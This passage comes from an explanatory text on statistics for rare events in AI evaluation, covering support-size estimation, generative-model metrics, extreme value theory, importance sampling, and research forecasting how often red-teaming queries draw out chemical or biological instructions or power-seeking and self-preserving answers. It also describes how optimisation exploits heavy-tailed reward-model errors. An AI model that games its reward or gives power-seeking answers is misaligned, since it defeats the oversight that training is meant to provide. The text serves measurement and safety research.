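The million hypothetical rare words make it impossible to put an upper bound on Shakespeare's vocabulary, but they would hardly ever matter to a reader. The effective support size leaves out such outcomes by counting only the fewest outcomes that together hold at least 1 − ε of the probability, for a chosen fraction ε. When ε is 0.1%, a billion outcomes that share a millionth of the probability have no effect on it.

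The effective support size, unlike the support size, can have an upper bound without any assumption about the distribution. When the company split its sample in half, the kinds in the first half covered all but at most 0.31% of conversations, with 95% confidence. If the first half contained 180 kinds, then the effective support size at ε = 0.31% is at most 180, with the same confidence.

Counting distinct kinds gives a lower bound. If a sample contains fewer kinds than the effective support size, the unseen kinds together hold more than ε of the probability, so the next draw has a more than ε chance of being new. For any r up to the effective support size, collecting r kinds therefore takes at most r/ε draws on average.

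Ferreira Pinto and Harms illustrate the problem with a collector who has 10,000 jars and wants one specimen of each fish species in a lake. The collector needs to know whether the lake has at most 10,000 species, or whether any 10,000 species would leave out at least 0.1% of the fish. In the second case, a collector who counts species may need to catch up to about 10 million fish to fill the jars and find one more species.

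A method by Ferreira Pinto and Harms, which first appeared in 2024, can use fewer draws. For a limit of N species, it takes on the order of N · ln(1/ε)/(ε · ln N) draws. With probability at least 3/4, its estimate is at least the effective support size (or N, if that is smaller) and at most 1 + ε times the true support size. For the fish, ln(1/ε)/ln N is 6.9/9.2, so the number of draws is only about a quarter smaller than N/ε, ignoring constant factors.

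*Optimal Support Size Testing* (Wang, October 2026) removed the ln(1/ε) from the requirement, which makes it the best possible up to a constant. It also removed the factor of 1 + ε, so the number returned is at most the true support size with probability at least 2/3. The improvement is theoretical for now, because Wang chose the constants for simplicity, and with those constants the method just counts distinct outcomes unless N is above about 10^444.

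### Looking for duplicates in a model's output

The same questions apply to models that generate images or text. A model may produce convincing outputs but only a narrow range of them, a fault called mode collapse. This was a particular concern with generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train an image generator against a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell generated images from real ones.

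Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, used the birthday paradox to estimate how many distinct images a GAN can produce. If a model produces each of N images with equal probability, a batch of s images contains a duplicate with probability of about 1 − e^(−s²/(2N)). This reaches 50% when N is about 0.72 · s², which they round to s². They generated a batch, used a program to pick out the 20 most similar pairs, and checked by eye for duplicates. They repeated this with other batch sizes.

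| Model and images | Batch size with a 50% chance of a duplicate | Implied support (s²) | Images in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, faces | 400 | 160,000 | Over 200,000 |
| ALI, faces | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Over 200,000 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes | 500 | 250,000 | 6,000 |
| Stacked GAN, cars | 50 | 2,500 | 6,000 |

The duplicates did not resemble the closest training images, so the models had not just memorised their data. For DCGAN, the support size implied by the test grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off. These models are obsolete, but the test needs only samples and a rule for what counts as a duplicate, so researchers can apply it to newer models too.

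A model with a large support can still produce frequent duplicates, because the chance that two draws match is the sum of the squared probabilities, which depends mainly on the most common outputs. If one image has a probability of 10% and the remaining probability is spread over billions of others, a batch of 20 contains a duplicate 61% of the time. Arora and Zhang give a similar example and argue that putting so much probability on one image would also be a fault. This happened with one of their models, where about 5% of the bedroom images showed the same noise pattern.

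They also state a theorem that converts the duplicate rate into an upper limit on the number of images that hold nearly all the probability, but it cannot be right in general. If one image has a probability of 2% and a billion others share the rest equally, a batch of 84 contains a duplicate half the time. Their formula then gives a limit of about 5,000 images for 99.9% of the probability, but the true number is almost a billion.

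The absence of duplicates is better evidence. A model with 100,000 equally likely images would produce a duplicate in 99.3% of batches of 1,000, so several batches without one would rule out such a model, provided the checkers don't miss any duplicates. But a model could pass this test and still never produce certain kinds of real image, because the test doesn't compare the model's images with real data.

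### Precision and recall

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, compare the two sets directly:

1. A trained neural network converts every real and generated image into a list of numbers, so that each image becomes a point in space.
2. Around each real point, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest real neighbour. Together, these balls estimate the support of the real distribution.
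3. Do the same for the generated points.
4. Precision is the share of generated points that fall inside any real ball, and recall is the share of real points that fall inside any generated ball.

Low precision means the model produces unrealistic images, and low recall means it fails to produce some kinds of real image. The metric is still in use, for example in *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025).

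Balls around isolated points can be very large. Suppose we compare a chatbot's replies with human ones by length alone, and human replies are spread evenly between 100 and 2,000 words. The chatbot writes 999 replies of 290 to 310 words, which cover about 1% of the human range. Its thousandth reply is 2,000 words long. With k = 3, the ball around that reply has a radius of about 1,690 words and contains every human reply longer than 310 words, so this one reply raises recall from about 1% to 90%.

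The same weakness lets a nearly useless model get a perfect score. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes a model that outputs only the two training images furthest apart. Both are real, so precision is 1. With k = 1, the ball around each image reaches the other and contains all the training data, so recall on new real images is very likely to be 1.

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem et al., 2020) proposes fixing this by drawing balls only around real points. Coverage is the share of these balls that contain at least one generated point. In the chatbot example it is below 2%, because the 2,000-word reply falls inside only a few small balls. Density, which replaces precision, is the number of balls that contain a generated point, divided by k and averaged over all generated points. An oversized ball around a real outlier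 therefore adds only 1/k to a point's score, whereas under precision it would count in full. The method assumes that real data has fewer outliers than generated data, which *Rarity Score* (2022) describes as generally true.

Even a perfect model has an expected coverage below 1. Suppose the real and generated samples are equally large and come from the same distribution. The ball around a real sample contains no generated samples when that sample's k nearest neighbours in the combined set are all real. This happens with a probability of about 1/2^k, so the expected coverage is about 87.5% for k = 3 and 97% for k = 5. A tester can bring it close to 1 by choosing a larger k.

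*A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) reports that density becomes unreliable as the number of samples grows very large. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (2023) uses points on spheres of different sizes to show that precision and recall stop treating the two distributions symmetrically in spaces with many dimensions. More samples reduced the asymmetry in 16 dimensions but made no visible difference above 64. The paper's theory suggests that the number of samples would have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions to compensate.

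Räisä and colleagues tested the existing metrics on simple artificial data where the right answer is known, and concluded in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (2025) that none is suitable for absolute evaluation. On this view, a recall of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, though comparing two models may still be informative. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes modified versions of density and coverage in response. It also reports that seven of the pass-or-fail results for existing metrics changed when the benchmark was rerun with the original code, because the random seeds varied between runs. A single pass or fail on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about any metric.

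None of these metrics can show whether a model covers rare outcomes. Suppose a tester uses 10,000 real images, and the model never produces one kind of image that makes up 0.1% of them. Coverage falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the roughly 0.2 points it varies by chance for a good model with k = 5. A kind with a probability of 1 in 100,000 is usually absent from the real sample, and then the model's failure to produce it doesn't affect the score.

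## Extrapolating beyond the largest observed value

Reply lengths can be ordered, so the long replies in a sample can help estimate how often even longer ones will occur. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for making such estimates, and hydrologists have long used it to predict floods larger than any on record.

### A common form for tails

The central limit theorem describes averages, which tend towards a normal distribution whatever the data look like. A. A. Balkema, Laurens de Haan and James Pickands proved a counterpart for tails in the mid-1970s. Fix a high threshold u, keep only the observations above it (the exceedances), and record by how much each one exceeds u. Under mild conditions, as u rises towards the top of the distribution, these excesses come ever closer to following a single formula, the generalised Pareto distribution:

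P(excess > x) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ stretches or shrinks the tail, and the shape ξ determines its type. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, the tail stops at a maximum value, σ/|ξ| above the threshold. If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power law. A uniform distribution has a shape of −1, the exponential and normal distributions have a shape of 0, and a tail that falls as 1/x² has a shape of 0.5.

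This formula has a property called threshold stability. Suppose the excesses over u follow it, and raise the threshold to v. Dividing P(excess > v − u + x) by P(excess > v − u) gives

(1 + ξx/(σ + ξ(v − u)))^(−1/ξ)

which is the same formula with the same shape and a new scale. A tail that has settled into a final form must keep that form when the threshold rises, and only this family does.

The theorem describes a limit, so it does not show how high the threshold must be for a particular distribution. Its conditions also exclude tails that never approach a limiting shape, like those in Mossel and Ohannessian's impossibility proof, and no finite sample can confirm that a tail meets the conditions.

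### Working out a tail probability

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u and count the exceedances, k out of n observations.
2. Fit σ and ξ to the excesses, usually by maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable.
3. Check the fit by plotting the observed excesses against those the formula predicts, and repeat the fit at other thresholds.
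4. Multiply the share of observations above the threshold by the fitted tail: P(X > u + x) ≈ (k/n) · (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Suppose the company tests a new version of its chatbot that writes longer replies. Of 2,000 replies, 100 exceed 6,000 tokens, and the fit gives a scale of 1,000 tokens and a shape of 0. The company wants to know how often a reply will exceed 16,000 tokens. That is 10,000 tokens above the threshold, or ten times the scale, so the estimate is 0.05 × e^(−10), or about 2.3 in a million.

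The standard error of the fitted shape is about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.1 here. A 95% interval therefore runs from about −0.2 to 0.2.

| Tail shape | Longest possible reply | Chance of a reply over 16,000 tokens | Such replies per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 11,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 16,000 tokens | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | No limit | 2.3 in a million | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | No limit | 4.9 in 100,000 | 49 |
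| 0.2 | No limit | 2.1 in 10,000 | 206 |

The data are compatible with every row, so the company cannot tell whether such replies are impossible or will occur 200 times a day. The table uses a scale of 1,000 tokens in every row, which slightly exaggerates the range. When the shape and scale are fitted together, a higher shape comes with a smaller scale, because the average excess, σ/(1 − ξ), has to match the data. With a shape of 0.2, the scale would fall to about 800 tokens, and the chance of a reply over 16,000 tokens would fall to about 1 in 10,000.

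A larger sample narrows the range slowly. With 50,000 replies and 2,500 exceedances, the standard error of the shape falls to 0.02, and the estimates range from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 90,000. If none of the 50,000 replies exceeded 16,000 tokens, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1 in 17,000 without any assumption about the tail. The fitted upper limit is about five times lower but is valid only if the formula already describes the tail above 6,000 tokens.

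### Where the tail begins

A high threshold leaves few exceedances and makes the estimates noisy, while a low one biases them by including ordinary observations that don't follow the tail formula. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, review more than 40 ways to choose a threshold.

Normally distributed data show how large the bias can be. The shape of a normal distribution's tail approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but so slowly that fits to real samples give a negative shape. A formula that Belzile and Davison quote for the shape at a finite threshold gives about −0.20 at the top 5% of a normal distribution and −0.08 at the top 0.1%. Extending the tail from the top 5% with a shape of −0.20 puts its endpoint about four standard deviations above the mean, but about 27 in a million draws from the normal distribution lie beyond that point.

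The simplest rule is to keep a fixed share of the largest values in the data. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* (2025) describes 1% as often reasonable. Belzile and Davison object to fixed shares because the estimates converge on the truth only if the share shrinks as the sample grows. They also recommend keeping at least about 20 exceedances.

Graphs can help a tester choose the threshold. By threshold stability, the average excess over a threshold v is a straight-line function of v, with slope ξ/(1 − ξ), wherever the formula holds. A tester can plot the average excess against the threshold and look for the point where the graph becomes straight. A second graph, of the fitted shape against the threshold, should be flat from that point up. Both graphs are hard to read because estimates at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data and very few observations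 lie above the highest thresholds.

Belzile and Davison tried many of the methods on summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016, a record with 3,311 days of more than 2 mm. Three automatic procedures chose thresholds of 0, 13.6 and 47.6 mm. The shape estimates from different models ranged from 0.06 to 0.29. In the chatbot example, with the scale fixed, shapes of 0.06 and 0.29 give probabilities that differ by a factor of 23.

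The estimated once-in-100-years rainfall was much more stable, and under maximum likelihood it barely changed with the threshold. But the record covers 139 years, so that estimate lies within the range of the data. Its stability is weak evidence that a once-in-10,000-years estimate would also be stable.

A good fit above the threshold does not guarantee a good extrapolation either. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, fitted such models to the lengths of 14,301 replies from GPT-4o. Their best model explained 99.93% of the variation in the cumulative distribution, against 99.8% for a simpler one. Both figures mostly reflect the fit to ordinary replies, because the longest 1% can shift the cumulative curve by at most one percentage point. Jiao and colleagues classify the lengths as having a bounded tail, so their fitted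 model implies a maximum length, but the percentage of variation explained hardly tests that maximum.

*Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a model extrapolates correctly. The method came out of a competition to estimate how often three extreme rainfall events occur across 50 runs of a climate model. It compares the largest observations with the model's predictions for them and keeps a running total of the differences. If the model extrapolates correctly, this total has no tendency to drift, so steady drift is evidence against the model. The test can use only the extremes in the sample, so it cannot check predictions about values far beyond them.

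### The Hill estimator

Many studies of heavy tails use an older method that Bruce Hill published in 1975. It averages the logarithms of the k largest values, each divided by the next value down the list, the (k + 1)th largest:

ξ̂ = (1/k) · Σ ln(X_i / X_(k+1))

If the tail is an exact power law, each of these logarithms is exponentially distributed with mean ξ, so their average estimates ξ with a standard error of ξ/√k. For a shape of ξ = 0.2 and k = 100 exceedances, the standard error is 0.02, compared with 0.12 for maximum likelihood.

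The precision comes from assuming that the tail is a power law. The estimator uses values above a positive threshold, so it always returns a positive number, whatever the true shape. On exponential data, which have a shape of 0, the top 5% give an average estimate of about 0.26. With 100 exceedances, the standard error would seem to be 0.026, so a tester would confidently report a heavy tail that doesn't exist. Adding 10 to every value lowers the estimate to about 0.07, even though the tail's shape is unchanged.

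Using fewer exceedances reduces the bias but increases the noise, so testers plot the estimate against k, the number of exceedances, and look for a flat stretch. Belzile and Davison call this notoriously difficult because the graph wanders like a random walk. On the Padua data, the Hill estimates were much higher than the maximum likelihood ones, and the extrapolated 100-year rainfall rose steadily as k increased.

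### What it is worth to know the family

The uncertainty about shape disappears if the tester already knows which family the data come from. Estimating a probability p by counting takes a number of draws proportional to 1/p. *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Ahn, Juneja and colleagues, 2025) shows that fitting the known family takes only on the order of the square of ln(1/p) draws for exponential data, Pareto data (exact power laws) and normal data with unknown mean and variance. If the variance of the normal distribution is known, on the order of ln(1/p) draws are enough.

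For exponential data, the estimate of the probability p of exceeding x is e^(−λ̂x), where λ̂ is the fitted rate. The relative error of λ̂ is about 1/√n, and the exponent λx equals ln(1/p), so the relative error of the estimate of p is about ln(1/p)/√n. At p = 1 in a million, ln(1/p) is 13.8, so a relative error of 10% takes about 19,000 draws, compared with 100 million if p is estimated by counting.

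Choosing the wrong family of distributions can make the estimate very inaccurate. In an example from Ahn and colleagues, the data have mean 10 and variance 2. A normal distribution fitted to them gives a probability of about 4 in a million of exceeding 16.3, while a generalised Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gives a probability about a thousand times higher.

Extreme value theory does not require choosing a distribution family, but in their simulations it needed more draws than counting to estimate probabilities of at least 1 in a million. They drew data from an exact generalised Pareto distribution with a shape of 0.5 and estimated tail probabilities with a refined Hill estimator. They conclude that counting may be more reliable for probabilities between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, where practitioners often use extreme value methods.

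Part of this result depends on the estimator. If the data follow the formula exactly, the standard large-sample theory for maximum likelihood implies that about 110,000 draws would estimate a 1-in-a-million probability to within 10%, roughly a thousandth as many as counting needs. Another of their experiments, which is harder to dismiss, used a distribution whose tail is close to a power law but includes a slowly changing logarithmic factor. For a probability of about 1 in a million, their estimate was still more than 10% off after more than a billion draws, at every threshold they tried. Counting would find about 1,000 events in a billion draws, giving a relative standard error of 3%.

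When the expected number of events is below one, as in the company's test, a tester can't rely on counting and needs outside knowledge to narrow the range. For example, if a quantity must have a maximum, the shape parameter must be negative. *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory* assumes that a network's errors have a maximum, and derives a new estimator because the standard ones often return a positive shape parameter anyway.

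### Forecasting the riskiest query

The company could also apply extreme value methods to each test query's probability of failure. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability and forecast its maximum when the number of queries grows a hundredfold.

They first convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, but the score has no upper limit, so a tail formula without an endpoint can fit it. They then assume that the share of queries with a score above ψ, written S(ψ), satisfies

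ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

for high scores. They estimate a and b by fitting a straight line through the ten highest scores. The forecast for the riskiest of n queries is the score at which the line gives S = 1/n, converted back to a probability.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. The values of −ln p are 13.8 and 9.2, a fall of one third for a tenfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 queries is two more tenfold increases, so −ln p falls by a third twice more, to 4.1. The forecast for the riskiest query is e^(−4.1), or about 1.7%, which is 170 times the highest probability in the test.

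A straight line on these axes is an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the extreme value distribution that corresponds to a shape of 0. They assume this shape rather than estimate it. With ten points, the standard error of an estimated shape would be about 0.3, too large to be useful. They expect a shape of 0 by analogy with training, where a model's error on text falls as a power of the computing power spent, and argue that searching through more queries is like optimising for longer. They recognise that the theory allows other shapes and suggest testing the fit of each in future work.

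The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out instructions for making or using it. For each of four models, the researchers measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they read directly from the model's token probabilities. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

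| Forecasts of the riskiest query | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Across all test sizes, 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts of these small probabilities were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 86% for the 900-query tests alone. Larger tests gave better forecasts. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Most forecasts were therefore useful, but the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by more than a factor of a thousand on average.

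The Gumbel-tail method overestimated risk about twice as often as it underestimated it, and overestimates are the safer error. The log-normal baseline fits the whole distribution, so ordinary queries determine its tail, and it usually underestimated risk. The gap between the methods was wider in forecasts of how many queries would exceed a set risk level, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the Gumbel-tail method and 3.7 for the baseline.

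In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times and checked the answers for a keyword that any useful answer would contain. The probability of that keyword is closer to real misuse than the probability of one fixed sentence. The average forecast error fell to 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.47 powers of ten from using the highest probability in the test as the forecast. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. The method beat the baseline on single questions, but the two did about equally well on averages over ten questions.

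All the forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries. That assumption fails when attackers adapt to a model's refusals or users find new uses for the model. Jones and colleagues also tested forecasts only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, because they needed the true answer to check against. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and any error in the slope compounds at each one.

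Angell and colleagues made a related forecast without fitting a tail. Their data were the estimated probabilities of a harmful reply to the reworded requests, 7,725 prompts in all. They used 30% of the prompts to predict the risk from the other 70%. If F(τ) is the share of prompts in the first group with a probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

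For example, if 1% of the prompts exceed τ, the chance that at least one of 100 new prompts does is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The forecasts closely matched the results on the held-out prompts at several values of τ.

This works only for risk levels that some test prompt has already exceeded, because above the highest observed probability F(τ) is 1 and the forecast is zero for any n. The split was also random over individual prompts, so almost every request had rewordings on both sides, and the "unseen" prompts were new wordings of familiar requests. The forecast would probably be less accurate for requests on new topics. The probabilities measure harm more directly than those in the main experiment by Jones and colleagues, because they cover any reply that a judge model considers harmful. Angell and colleagues suggest using such estimates in the Gumbel-tail method.

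### Tail shape and learned rewards

Tail shape also matters when a developer trains a model to get high scores. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on human ratings and then train a language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model makes errors, so developers usually penalize the language model for moving far from its original version, as measured by KL divergence. They hope the reward model's scores can be trusted for replies similar to those it learned from.

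Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty fails if the errors have a heavy tail, one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential. For any heavy-tailed reward distribution, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality has a light tail, these models may be no better than the original.

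Their proof moves a small share of replies, c/t, to rewards above a high level t. This raises the average reward by about c or more. The cost in KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · ln(1/P(reward > t))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount falls to zero as t rises. If the probability of a reward above t falls as 1/t³, moving 1% of replies to rewards above 1,000 raises the average by at least 10, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Moving 1 in 100,000 replies to rewards above a million also raises it by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.0003. With an exponential tail e^(−t), each move would require a divergence of about 10.

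By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that relaxing the penalty improves true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is unbounded above.

They looked for heavy tails in the scores of two small reward models. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 replies written by Llama 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B. The scores of the Llama replies looked roughly normal and the Hill estimate never settled, so they found no sign of a heavy tail. For random sequences on Starling, the Hill estimate was about 0.20, which is weak evidence of a heavy tail because the estimator gives a similar value for exponential data.

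A sample of 16,000 replies cannot show what happens at 1 in a billion, a level training might reach. The researchers therefore also used an optimisation method to search for token sequences with very high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the language model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it for 1% of replies would raise the average reward by about 0.02 and produce a KL divergence of 13.35. A stronger search might find something worse. A reward model that reads texts of limited length has a finite number of inputs, and therefore a highest score. The practical question is whether the tail of its scores behaves like a heavy one over the range that training can reach.

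The positive result requires the reward model's errors to be independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice. Earlier work found that optimising too hard against small reward models lowers true quality. Since the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured were light-tailed, they suspect that the errors in the earlier work depended on quality. A light tail alone therefore does not make the penalty sufficient. Developers can prevent the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but a stock-trading system trained this way, for example, would learn to ignore very large gains and losses.

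### Measuring tail shape in language models

If tail shape matters this much, evaluators might want to report it for each model. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) examined whether it adds information beyond the average score and the expected shortfall (here the average of the worst 10% of scores). The test used four open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, 30,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, and the Detoxify classifier, which rated each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1. Zhou set the criteria for a positive finding before the main runs.

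The number of exceedances needed follows from the standard error. Two estimated shapes near 0, each from k exceedances, differ by chance with a standard error of √(2/k). Detecting a true difference Δ at the 5% level 80% of the time takes

k ≈ 2 × 2.80²/Δ² = 15.7/Δ²

exceedances per model. With a threshold at the top 5% of scores, the test needs 20 times as many prompts.

| Difference in shape | Exceedances per model | Prompts per model |
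|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |
| 0.07 | 3,204 | 64,080 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |

Zhou treats these as minimum numbers. The rules also required non-overlapping confidence intervals and an estimated difference above 0.10. In simulations with 1,570 exceedances, a true difference of 0.10 passed 46% of the time, and a true difference of about 0.15 passed 80% of the time.

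Three findings that looked publishable turned out to be false. The earliest came from a pilot with 2,000 prompts, where the estimated shape rose from 0.69 to 0.97 when Zhou added random noise to one model's input. The fits passed a standard goodness-of-fit test, but each estimate used only 100 exceedances, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the two shapes were 0.907 and 0.916.

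Those values result from a second error. On the 0-to-1 scale, the four models had estimated shapes between 0.9 and 1.2 at the top 5% of scores. A shape of 1 or more implies an infinite average, which is impossible for a score that cannot exceed 1. The scores of highly toxic replies cluster just below 1, which the tail formula cannot describe. For Mistral-Nemo, 14% of the scores in the top 1% were above 0.9, and the estimated shape there fell to −1.01. The goodness-of-fit test detected this problem and rejected the formula for three of the four models at the top 5%.

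Zhou then converted each score s to ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit and turns 0.9 into 2.2 and 0.999 into 6.9. At the top 1%, the formula now fitted all four models, with shapes between −0.18 and 0, and the apparent heavy tails disappeared. The shape depends on the scale of measurement as well as on the model. For example, if the converted scores have an exponential tail, the tail of the original scores is bounded. The conversion doesn't change the probability that a reply scores above 0.99 on the original scale.

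The third false finding appeared when Zhou compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds between the top 5% and the top 1%. Only at the top 3% did Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B seem to have different shapes, with a gap of 0.139 and non-overlapping intervals. Qwen's estimate was positive only at that threshold, and its estimates had a standard deviation of 0.168 across thresholds. Zhou's rules required the estimate to stay within 0.05 at neighbouring thresholds, so Zhou rejected the finding, which someone who looked only at the top 3% would have had no reason to doubt.

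In the final comparison at the top 1%, no pair passed. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had similar enough averages and expected shortfalls to be tested, and their shapes differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. Zhou concludes that the test found no difference of at least 0.10, not that none exists. Even this overstates what the test could show, because the top 1% of 30,000 prompts contains about 300 exceedances, fewer than the required 500. By the formula above, 300 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. Zhou also chose this threshold after seeing the data, because it was the only one where the tail formula fitted all four models. For a second measure, which scored each reply by how improbable it was under another model, the tail formula failed the goodness-of-fit test for every model at every threshold.

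Zhou considers the light tails on the converted scale consistent with what Kwa and colleagues found for reward models. But even a precise shape estimate of 0 would not settle whether a KL penalty can work, because the exponential and log-normal distributions both have a shape of 0. Kwa and colleagues' proof of failure applies to the log-normal, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential, but not to the exponential.

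## Sampling rare events more often and correcting for it

Tail fitting extends a sample by assuming a shape for the unseen tail. A tester who controls the sampling can instead sample failures more often and then correct the estimate for the oversampling. The correction is exact, so this method needs no assumption about the tail, but it requires the tester to know roughly where the failures are.

### Importance sampling

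Suppose the lethal-dose replies all come from questions about doses. These make up 1 in 1,000 of the chatbot's conversations, and the chatbot answers 1 in 100 of them with a lethal dose, so p is again 1 in 100,000. The company tests on a mixture, called the proposal distribution, in which half of the conversations contain a dose question, instead of sampling real traffic. Ten thousand test conversations include about 5,000 dose questions and about 50 failures.

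The raw rate of 50 in 10,000 is 500 times too high. To correct it, the company weights each conversation by its probability in real traffic divided by its probability in the proposal. A conversation with a dose question has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and any other has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by n gives 50 × 0.002/10,000, or 1 in 100,000.

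To see why this works in general, write P(x) for the real probability of a conversation x, Q(x) for its probability under the proposal, and f(x) for 1 if it is a failure and 0 if not. Then

p = Σ P(x) · f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x)

The last sum is the average of weight times f over draws from Q, so the estimate is unbiased, but only if Q can produce every failure that P can. The tester must also be able to calculate the weights. If dose questions really make up 1 in 500 conversations, the company's estimate is half of what it should be, and nothing in the test would show the error.

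The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) · (Σ P(x)² · f(x)/Q(x) − p²)

In the example, every failure has a weight of 0.002, so the sum is p × 0.002, or 2 in 100 million. The standard error is 14% of p. Counting failures in 10,000 ordinary conversations would give a standard error of 316% of p, and reducing it to 14% would take about 5 million conversations.

The variance is zero if the proposal produces only failures, in the same proportions as real traffic does:

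Q(x) = P(x) · f(x)/p

Every draw is then a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single draw gives p. Nobody can build this proposal directly, because its formula contains p, but a good proposal comes close to it. It produces failures often, and it produces the different kinds of failure in roughly the same proportions as real use does.

### How many draws it takes

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) showed in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* that importance sampling needs roughly exp(D) draws, where D is the KL divergence from the target distribution to the proposal. D is the average, over draws from the target, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each draw is under the target than under the proposal. The number of draws needed is about 150 when D is 5 and about 485 million when D is 20.

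For a rare event, the target is the distribution of real failures alone. If the tester samples real traffic, each failure is 1/p times as likely under this target as under the proposal, so exp(D) is 1/p, as in ordinary counting. In the dose example, exp(D) falls from 100,000 to 200.

With far fewer than exp(D) draws, the estimate is usually too low because most of the target's probability lies on outcomes that the proposal has not yet produced.

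A well-chosen proposal can make an extremely rare event easy to measure. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider the chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 1.5 in 10^17. If the tester simulates a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, more than half of the runs show the event and exp(D) is only about 5. Five hundred runs give a relative standard error of about 10%. (They print figures near 10^−45 for the probability and 10^28 for exp(D), but both are miscalculations.)

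Text is harder because D adds up over the tokens of a reply. If the proposal differs from the distribution of real failures by an average of 0.1 per token, D is 20 for a 200-token reply. A proposal that looks close to the target at each token can therefore still need hundreds of millions of draws.

### A low estimate with a small apparent error

Suppose the chatbot also recommends lethal doses in some conversations where the user doesn't ask about a dose, for instance when a user asks for a herbal remedy. These failures have a total probability of 3 in 100,000, so the true p is 4 in 100,000. The company doesn't know about these failures and uses the same proposal as before.

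Only half of the test conversations lack a dose question, so a test of 10,000 draws contains 0.15 herbal failures on average. In 86% of tests there are none, and the estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of 14% and a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1.3 in 100,000. The true value is three times the upper end of that interval. In the other tests, each herbal failure has a weight of 1.998 and so adds 20 in 100,000 to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but almost no single test gives a value close to the true one.

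Here exp(D) is about 8,900, so the company's 10,000 draws exceed it. But D is an average, and the ratios behind it vary widely. A real failure of the dose kind is 50 times likelier under the target than under the proposal, while one of the herbal kind is about 50,000 times likelier. Chatterjee and Diaconis account for this by letting the required sample size differ from exp(D) by a factor that depends on the spread.

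In November 2026, Beh, Flayac and colleagues replaced that range with an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. The relative error of the estimate goes to zero if and only if a typical real failure's ratio of target probability to proposal probability, divided by n, also goes to zero. In the example, three quarters of real failures have a ratio of about 50,000, so the company needs many times 50,000 draws.

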